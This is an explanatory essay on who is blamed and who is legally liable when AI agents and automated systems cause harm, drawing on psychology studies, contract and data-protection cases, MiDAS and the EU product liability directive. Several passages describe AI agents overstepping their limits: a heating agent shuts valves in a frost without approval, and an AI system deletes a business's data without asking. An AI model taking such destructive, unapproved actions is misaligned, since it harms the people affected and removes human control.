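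Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied something closer to an AI agent. British and American participants read a story about a user, an AI system and a theft from hacked bank accounts, then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. About 50 to 90 people read each version of the story.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
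|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told a person to make money, and the person chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

When the same party chose the hacking and carried it out, participants put most of the blame on that party, whether it was the human or the AI. Blame therefore didn't always go to the nearest human, since the user in the second row did not take most of it. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had.

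In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests and a user who left the agent unsupervised. Participants judged that the developer had caused the theft about as much as the AI had. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They also rated the user lower when the story described a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. The user then scored 28 for blame, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, while the model scored 70 and the tool 79. A person in a long execution chain may therefore attract less blame simply because there are more components to share it.

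I think the two groups of results are compatible.

 

The driver of a car with a steering wheel has an obvious chance to prevent the crash, but the user in the hacking story had asked for nothing wrong and had no duty to watch. The participants also read a full account of what everyone had done. By contrast, newspaper readers in March 2018 had seen the video of Vasquez looking down, but the NTSB had not yet published anything about Uber's braking software.

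### When there is no operator

There is much less evidence about chains of automated systems in which nobody drives, monitors or approves. None of these experiments includes an on-call engineer or an employee who wrote an agent's standing instructions, so any prediction about whether people would blame them has to rely on similar cases.

The engineer at the heating company is probably more exposed to blame than the story suggests. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reviews earlier research which found that people shift responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the occupant has no switch, wheel or pedals. An engineer with an override looks more like a driver than a passenger, even if the alert arrived too late to be useful. A log showing that the alert reached the engineer's phone could also count against the engineer, as the video did against Vasquez.

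The hacking study suggests that the blame an employee gets depends partly on how they worded the instructions. Someone who told the agent to shut substations at times of low demand might get much more of the blame than someone who told it to reduce heat losses. But the user who ordered the hacking in the study was a criminal, so the difference would probably be smaller for an employee who was merely careless.

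People can also blame parties outside the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, they divided the fault again. Of the 190 people in this part of the analysis, 36% had initially given the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

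One juror assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, this juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. How common such shifts are depends on how the AI's share should be redistributed. If the company should absorb all of it, jurors moved some of it to the user or the victim instead in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure falls to 27%. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against users and victims, because the 73% figure includes jurors who only scaled up their original answers.

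In one of the four cases, which resembles the PocketOS deletion, an AI system deleted a business's data without asking anyone, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. When jurors could no longer blame the AI, they assigned the victim 41% of the fault on average. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case to make the victim partly at fault, so the number means little, but tenants who had ignored a frost notice could face a similar argument. The study treats the deploying company as a single party, so it can't show whether jurors would blame one of its employees.

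### Does requiring human oversight help?

Lawmakers often respond to automation by requiring a person to oversee it, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules have two flaws. First, the great majority of studies suggest that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. Second, officials who expect a human to catch these errors feel safe adopting a system they might otherwise reject, and its vendor and the policymakers who approved it face less pressure to answer for the harm. The overseer can then easily become a moral crumple zone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not noticing that a medical chatbot had recommended a dangerous drug.

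Overseers may also have a reason not to intervene. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) cite American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might therefore approve advice that seems doubtful, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check it.

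Bad job design explains some of these cases, and a defender of oversight can argue that people oversee machines well if they have enough time, the right information and the authority to stop the process. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading information, and the heating engineer had no way to stop the valve before it closed. But Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a few seconds to act and full authority to brake. She wasn't paying attention, and the NTSB warns that attention tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable, because there are fewer failures to notice.

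To keep operators attentive after the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera begin to address the weaknesses in supervision. This supports the reply only modestly, because Uber had by then restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, which would have made any operator's job easier.

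Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and rewrote its own software to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help. Similarly, with a temperature check in the heating company's valve controller, the tenants' heating would no longer depend on an engineer reading an alert in time.

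## Whose decision is it in law when software carries it out?

The heating company's purchasing agent ordered 90,000 euros of replacement heat before any employee knew about it. If the company refused to pay because no employee had agreed to the purchase, it would very probably lose in court. Contract law settled this question for organisations that run their own software long before language models existed. The law is much less settled when one organisation's software produces a score or recommendation and another organisation acts on it.

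### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the United States, the rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model text that almost every state has adopted. Under section 14, two computer programs can make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters had in mind a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier, whose computer confirms it and processes the shipment. The section also covers a program that deals with a person, such as a website that sells books.

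A contract normally requires that both sides intend to make it. According to the drafters' comments, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so a company forms that intention in advance, when it starts the program. They regarded the program as a tool with no will of its own, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw software that could learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, but thought that courts could adapt the definition of an "electronic agent" if such software appeared. Five years later, Matthias based his argument for a responsibility gap on such machines.

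Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, which also deals with most mistakes. However, the Act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a program cancel if they report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received, and have not already benefited from it. This protection does not cover a company whose own program makes the mistake. The parties cannot agree to waive the protection, which the drafters hoped would push companies to build in safeguards, such as a chance to correct an order before it goes through.

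The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a fuller text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it expressly covers systems that are not deterministic, in which the same input can produce different outputs. Most AI agents are of this kind. Four of its articles matter here:

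- **Article 5.** A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- **Article 7.** The parties can agree beforehand whose action an automated output counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the output was unexpected.
- **Article 8**, which countries may leave out. A supplier, for example, cannot hold a buyer to an automated order that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it.
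- **Article 10.** Nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a law solely because they used an automated system. (California now bars a comparable defence in lawsuits over harm that AI causes.)

Article 7 attributes the heat order to the heating company, which deployed the purchasing agent, set its limits and received the heat. The company could rely on Article 8 only if the order were plainly absurd. For example, a supplier who knew the size of the network could not enforce an automated order for 9 million euros of heat, but an order for 90,000 euros during a frost would not have looked strange to anyone.

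UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attribution links an output to a person and rules out the machine itself as the responsible party. Other law determines the consequences, including who pays. The Model Law also leaves open any claim the heating company may have against its vendor, although UNCITRAL recognised that companies now use systems that third parties operate and over which the companies have little control.

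### A sale at 250 times the market price

Attribution is easy to apply until the software strikes a terrible bargain. A court may then need to know what the people behind it had in mind, as it did in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded there through its own software. The trouble built up over six days in April 2017:

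1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. It had accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers.
2. The list of open orders ran down. With so few prices to go on, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available.
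3. B2C2's software also had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It fell back on a figure that Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had entered for an empty market: 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04.
4. The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". Quoine replied that the contracts were void because of a unilateral mistake. A court can set a contract aside on this ground if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court can also do so if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake, even if it didn't. But nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening,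 so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

B2C2's software was deterministic and could only do what its programmer, Boonen, had programmed it to do, so the majority looked at what he knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen had entered the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

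The majority also doubted that there had been a mistake of the relevant kind. Both programs had worked as their owners intended, and the customers' error was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's version of this test because it seemed to require a programmer to foresee a mistake. The majority answered that he need only expect mistakes of that type and design the software to profit from them, without foreseeing the particular mistake.

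Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had looked for knowledge at the wrong time. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the contracts, because people on both sides recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as they saw the trades, nobody else had acted on them, and they were easy to reverse. The majority thought that the parties had chosen to trade without a person checking each trade before it went through, and that a court should not add that check afterwards.

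The majority's rule is more predictable, but it gives a company some reason not to look at its own trades, because it cannot exploit a mistake it doesn't know about. The majority limited this problem by extending the test past the time of programming. If Boonen had learned about the breakdown on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 would have been in a much weaker position.

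The programmer test may not transfer to AI agents, because nobody typed a price into the heating company's purchasing agent the way Boonen typed the number 10. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, and the appeal judges based their reasoning on deterministic programs. A court could instead look at whoever wrote the agent's instructions and spending limits. Article 8 of the Model Law avoids part of the difficulty, because it depends on what the buyer could reasonably have expected and does not require a programmer. But it also depends on what the seller should have known, and if a program represents the seller too, the disagreement between Mance and the majority arises again.

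### Why software makes an odd employee

Air Canada tried more directly to separate itself from its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on the airline's website while looking for flights. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot's answer suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's staff later explained that the airline did not allow this.

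Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage that Low (2024) sent to other lawyers. The airline seemed to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal considered it part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and found for Moffatt. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline had barely explained its argument, so the case is weak authority for anything complicated. But it does show that a company gains little by arguing that its software is a separate entity.

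The case would have been simpler if a human employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same answer, because an employer is vicariously liable for such a wrong even if it trained and supervised the employee perfectly. But a chatbot owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no wrong for which the airline could be vicariously liable. Moffatt's claim therefore depended on the airline itself having carelessly failed to make sure that the chatbot's answers were accurate. Such a claim could fail against a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

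Agency law fits no better, despite the term "electronic agent". A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and has authority to do certain things. If an employee buys far more heat than the company has authorised, and the supplier knows this, the company can usually refuse the deal. A program cannot agree to act for anyone, and it has technical permissions rather than authority. The purchasing agent may have been able to spend a million euros only because nobody set a lower limit.

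Without something like Article 8, the heating company may therefore find it harder to escape a bad contract made by software than one made by an employee. But automation may also make it harder for an injured tenant to recover damages from the company, because there is no careless employee whose wrong the company is liable for.

### When a score counts as a decision

In those cases each organisation was answering for software it used itself. Two organisations were involved in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but the agency disclosed only the score and a general outline of its method.

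OQ's case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because the bank made the decision.

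The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. One reason was that the score left the bank little to decide in practice. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) treats this finding of fact as decisive.

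The court's other reason was that people could otherwise be left without an explanation. The GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank could not have provided it. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that a lender generally doesn't have it. The heating engineer would face the same problem with the tenants. The court therefore placed the duty on the organisation that had the information. The bank may still have duties of its own. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, reads the ruling as placing the obligation on the agency "rather than just on the lender".

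This makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. SCHUFA might sell the same score to one bank that follows it automatically and to another that weighs it against a long interview. Only the first sale would clearly involve an automated decision, and the agency may not know what each bank does. The court also set no numerical threshold for how strongly a bank must rely on the score. But one advantage of judging by what happens in practice is that a bank could not easily avoid the ruling by having a clerk approve every refusal the score suggested.

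The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Michalsons notes that the case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The draft would let a company treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It does not change the meaning of "decision", so it would not move the duty from the agency back to the bank.

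Article 22 would not help the tenants whose pipes burst, because the agent closed a valve in response to substation readings and did not evaluate any of them individually. It could apply if the agent cut off particular flats after predicting that their occupants would not pay. The vendor might then be making automated decisions about those people, even though the heating company owned the valves and held the contracts with the tenants.

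### The vendor as the employer's agent

In the US case Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley is trying to use agency law to hold Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, liable. He alleges that its screening tools unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and his claims include discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer and had made no hiring decisions. According to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, Workday compared itself to a company that provides Excel training and then faces liability for a customer's accounts.

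Before the hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked both sides to consider a vendor that knowingly sells an employer a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employer doesn't know the tool does this. On Workday's reading of the law, the vendor would not be liable because it was not the employer, and the employer could say that it had not intended to discriminate. Like the judges in the SCHUFA case, Lin was concerned that dividing the work between two organisations might leave nobody answerable.

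On 12 July 2024 Lin allowed the claim to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. The employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's tools, including the power to reject some applicants automatically. Mobley had also argued that Workday was an employment agency, but Lin rejected this because, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers.

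The agent in this theory is Workday, the company, and its software is only the tool it allegedly uses to do the job. The theory therefore avoids the difficulty with Air Canada's chatbot, because a company can accept a task from an employer, owe duties to applicants, and has money to pay damages. The theory's weak point is delegation. An employer that reads every application and uses the software's ranking as a rough guide has delegated much less than one that lets the software send the rejection letters.

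Lin's latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned claims under California employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin dismissed part of the complaint but kept those claims because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from California. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated, and whether Workday is legally an agent is still an open question, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

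### How Michigan automated accusations of fraud

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which both judged people and started the process of taking their money, with disastrous results. The system cost 47 million dollars, and private contractors helped build it. The agency wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible. MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, with every step written by people and no machine learning.

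MiDAS sent a questionnaire to claimants it flagged for possible fraud. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) records that failing to return this form led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers. MiDAS therefore treated someone who never saw the questionnaire, or who ticked the wrong box by accident, the same as someone who had lied. It then charged the person with misrepresentation and demanded repayment with fines. If the person didn't pay, the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. None of these steps required an official to check whether fraud had occurred.

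Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman named Colvin, who claimed benefits in 2013 after a cleaning company let her go. She was eligible, but a letter from the agency accused her of fraud and demanded more than $13,000. She could not work out why, and did not know that thousands of others had received similar letters.

A state review of the period from October 2013 to August 2015 found that MiDAS had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people of fraud, an error rate of 93%, Courthouse News reported. That rate applies to the about 22,400 fraud findings that the system made without staff, not to all benefit claims, most of which never led to an accusation. Michigan Public's *Attorneys in unemployment fraud cases join forces* (2020) gives a higher total of more than 40,000 false accusations from 2013 to 2015.

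### Suing the people behind MiDAS

Some of the accused sued agency officials and contractors in federal court in Cahoo v. SAS. Their central claim was that the state had taken their property without due process, which generally requires notice and a fair chance to respond. Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* describes two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, as having had key roles in developing and introducing MiDAS. In March 2021 the judge ruled that the companies could be sued, according to the Sugar Law Center, whose lawyer represented the plaintiffs.

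The officials fared better in court. In June 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but decided that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. In American law, a person who seeks damages from an individual official for violating the constitution has to show what that official did and that it broke a clearly established rule. This is hard in any large agency, and harder when software makes the finding, because there is no caseworker who looked at Colvin's file and ignored the evidence. The agency saved work by removing the reviewers, but they were the people whose conduct a court could have examined most easily.

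The largest payment came from a separate lawsuit against the agency, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. The approval came more than eight years after the end of the period the state reviewed. Michigan's taxpayers funded the settlement, which did not require any official or contractor to contribute.

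### Who set the rule, who relied on it and who could have stopped it

The five disputes involve different areas of law, so a ruling in one doesn't decide the others. But we can compare where the decision was made in each and who was held responsible for it.

| Dispute | Who set the rule | Who relied on the output | Who could have stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoine | Boonen, for B2C2's price; Quoine, for the forced purchases | The exchange, which settled the trades automatically | Quoine, by updating its program or halting abnormal trades | The trades stood, and Quoine was in breach |
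| Moffatt | Air Canada | A customer | Air Canada, by checking the chatbot's answers | Air Canada was liable |
| SCHUFA | The credit agency | The bank | The bank, by assessing the application itself | The score can count as the agency's own decision |
| Mobley | Allegedly Workday | Employers | Employers, and perhaps Workday | The vendor must defend the case |
| MiDAS | The state agency and its contractors | The state agency | The state agency | The state paid, and the agency's leaders avoided a trial |

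In the contract dispute, the judges gave most weight to the people who had set the rule the software followed, because traders who choose to deal through software also accept its terms. Where a score or screening tool affected someone who had not chosen the software, the courts looked more at how heavily the bank or employer relied on it. A bank that follows a score almost every time has left its decision to the agency that produced the score, and an employer that lets software reject applicants has arguably done the same.

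Courts that decide whose act something was do not necessarily ask who could best have prevented it. The bank could have assessed OQ's application itself, but that did not protect SCHUFA. Michigan's agency could have had a caseworker review the finding before it demanded money. The agency eventually paid for not doing so, but its leaders were not personally liable.

All three tests attribute the valve's closure to the heating company. It accepted the settings, its controller acted on every command, and it could have required approval. The vendor helped set the rule by supplying those settings, but Mobley's theory depends on discrimination law and the SCHUFA ruling depends on the GDPR, so neither directly applies to a vendor whose product bursts pipes. Even if a court treats the closure as the heating company's own act, the injured tenant must still prove that the company was careless, or find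 a ground of liability that does not require carelessness, such as a product defect.

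## When does the maker pay under product liability law?

The injured tenant may have an easier claim against the vendor than against the heating company, because product liability depends on a defect in the product, not on carelessness. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends that disagreement. It covers products that companies first put on the market, or first use commercially, after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one until a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes one counts as a new launch. Suppose the heating vendor launched its agent in January 2027.

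### Who counts as the maker of software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now treats software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, but its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude information. This distinction could matter for a system that makes recommendations. In 2021 the CJEU held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

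The heating vendor would have a weak argument that bad advice about a valve is also just information. Under the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and here a controller executed the advice without anyone reading it. A vendor whose agent only advised an engineer would have a stronger argument. The heating vendor probably weakened its legal position by letting valve commands through without approval.

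Under the directive, a company can be liable as a manufacturer if it does any of the following:

- It develops the product, as a provider of an AI system does.
- It sells a product under its own name, even if another company built it.
- It develops a product for its own use.
- It makes a defective component that goes into the product with the main manufacturer's consent.
- It substantially modifies someone else's product without the original manufacturer's involvement, then supplies it or puts it into service.

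The vendor is clearly a manufacturer. The developer probably counts as the maker of a component, since the vendor built the agent on the developer's model. The heating company is normally neither. Januschewsky (2026) takes the view in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small businesses, that merely using AI internally does not turn a company into a manufacturer.

The heating company's position would change if it had built the agent itself from a general-purpose model. It might also change if the vendor had sold the agent only to give advice and the company had connected it to the valves. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Accepting settings the vendor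 supplied would hardly qualify.

If the vendor is based outside the EU, the tenants can also sue the importer or the vendor's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can sue the company that handled the product's warehousing and shipping, although a cloud service may not have one. A distributor is liable only if the tenants ask it to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier and it fails to do so within a month.

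### When an unpredictable agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it does not depend on what the heating company's buyers knew. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and whether it can keep learning after release.

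Matthias argued that a learning machine's unpredictability excused its manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council took nearly the opposite view, writing in the recitals that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This does not refute Matthias, who was writing about what is just, but it means that unpredictability alone is a poor legal excuse.

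The tenants still have to identify a defect, and one wrong recommendation may not be enough, since nobody can expect software to be right every time. They would have a stronger case if they argued that the agent's overall design was defective. People can reasonably expect that a product that runs a heating network will not cut off homes in a frost without checking the temperature or asking someone. If the vendor later added a temperature check, that alone would not prove the earlier version was defective.

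The vendor could not avoid liability by listing this danger in its manual, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. It would also struggle to blame the on-call engineer, because foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer therefore has to design for inattentive operators, even though the public tends to blame them after an accident.

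The vendor's responsibility continues after the sale. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence no longer applies when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the vendor replaced the underlying model in February and the new one handled frost worse, the vendor would be liable for the new defect.

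The directive does not, however, oblige anyone to issue updates, and its recitals would exempt a manufacturer whose customer failed to install a security update. If the heating company had refused an update that added a frost check, the vendor would probably rely on those recitals, and the tenants might have to prove that the heating company was careless after all.

### How the tenants would prove it

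The tenants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most of the evidence about the agent is on the vendor's computers, but Article 9 of the directive lets the tenants ask the court for it. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can limit who sees trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present technical material, such as thousands of lines of machine output, in a form that people can understand. The vendor can ask for evidence from the tenants too.

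Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the tenants would otherwise have to prove, although the vendor can rebut each presumption.

| What the court can presume | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use |
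| The defect caused the damage | The defect is established, and damage of this kind typically follows from it |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. It is less clear whether the valve's failure was obvious, because the tenants would say heating should obviously stay on in a frost, while the vendor would reply that every component worked as configured.

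The presumption for excessive difficulty fits AI better. A court deciding whether to apply it should consider whether the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The tenants have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they don't have to prove that it is or explain which features of the model cause the difficulty. They would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as the controller's record of the command and the temperature that night.

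Suppose the tenants ask for the agent's logs and the vendor produces nothing. The result depends on the reason:

- **The vendor has the logs but withholds them.** The court presumes that the agent was defective.
- **The law required the agent to be able to keep logs, and it could not.** The court also presumes a defect. The EU AI Act contains a logging requirement for high-risk systems.
- **The vendor never kept logs, or deleted them routinely, and no law required them.** Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the vendor has not breached it. The tenants would have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

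A vendor that kept no logs may therefore be better off than one that kept them and refused to hand them over. But it also has less evidence to rebut a presumption. If the agent did nothing unusual that night and the heating company's sensors were at fault, the logs might have been the only way to show it.

Companies that the tenants have not sued may hold some of the evidence. The developer may have a record of each request to its model, and the heating company has the controller's logs. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the tenants have a practical reason to sue the developer as well, if they have a plausible claim against it.

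### Defences, and several firms at once

The vendor might raise the development risk defence, arguing that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the vendor's own ignorance is irrelevant. The defence would probably fail here, because engineers have long known that language models make mistakes and that pipes freeze. It would have a better chance with a more unusual failure, such as a model reacting to a pattern in sensor data that no existing test could reveal.

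The developer has a different defence, since the maker of a component is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer would argue that its model produced a bad suggestion, as models sometimes do, and that the vendor chose to connect the model to valves without a check. This argument seems good unless the model was unusually poor at the task. The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore face fewer of these claims than its place at the start of the execution chain suggests.

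If both companies are liable, each owes the tenants the full amount, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. The heating company's carelessness does not reduce the vendor's liability to the tenants. That liability can be reduced if a tenant was at fault, for instance by ignoring instructions to drain the pipes. The vendor can limit its liability to the heating company by contract, but not its liability to the tenants.

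These rules remove much of the problem of many hands for injured people. The tenants need to find only one liable company that can pay, and the companies can dispute their shares of the compensation among themselves. Small software firms have some protection, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to recover the compensation from them.

### Which losses are left out

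The directive compensates only people, as opposed to companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The main exclusion is pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury or damage to property. This is how the losses in the heating case would divide:

| Loss | Recoverable from the vendor? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| The tenant's pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
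| Residents' ruined furniture | Yes, including items they also use for work |
| A home worker's equipment used only for work | No |
| Burst pipes in a flat whose owner lives there | Yes |
| Burst pipes in a building that a housing company owns | No, because a company cannot claim |
| A hotel for a family whose belongings were flooded | Probably, as a result of the property damage |
| A hotel for a family whose flat was only cold | No, because this is pure economic loss |
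| The heating company's 90,000 euros of replacement heat | No, because a company cannot claim and the loss is purely economic |

Much of the 2 million euros could therefore fall outside the directive. If a housing company owns the buildings, it would have to sue under a contract or prove negligence to recover the cost of repairs. An insurer that has compensated a resident can take over the resident's claim, but one that has compensated the housing company gets no claim under the directive, because the company had none.

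The directive limits claims for lost data more than claims for damaged objects. If an agent destroys a laptop that its owner uses both privately and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop, but if the agent only deletes files, the owner cannot claim for any that they used even partly for work. PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its deleted database, because the data were a company's business records.

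The directive also does not cover money that an agent spends or transfers. The French publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. The directive would not let those customers recover the money from the agent's vendor. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive either, so it would not have helped OQ or Derek Mobley. National governments cannot extend the directive's rules to these losses, but victims keep any claims they have under other laws.

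Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

### A right that depends on the country

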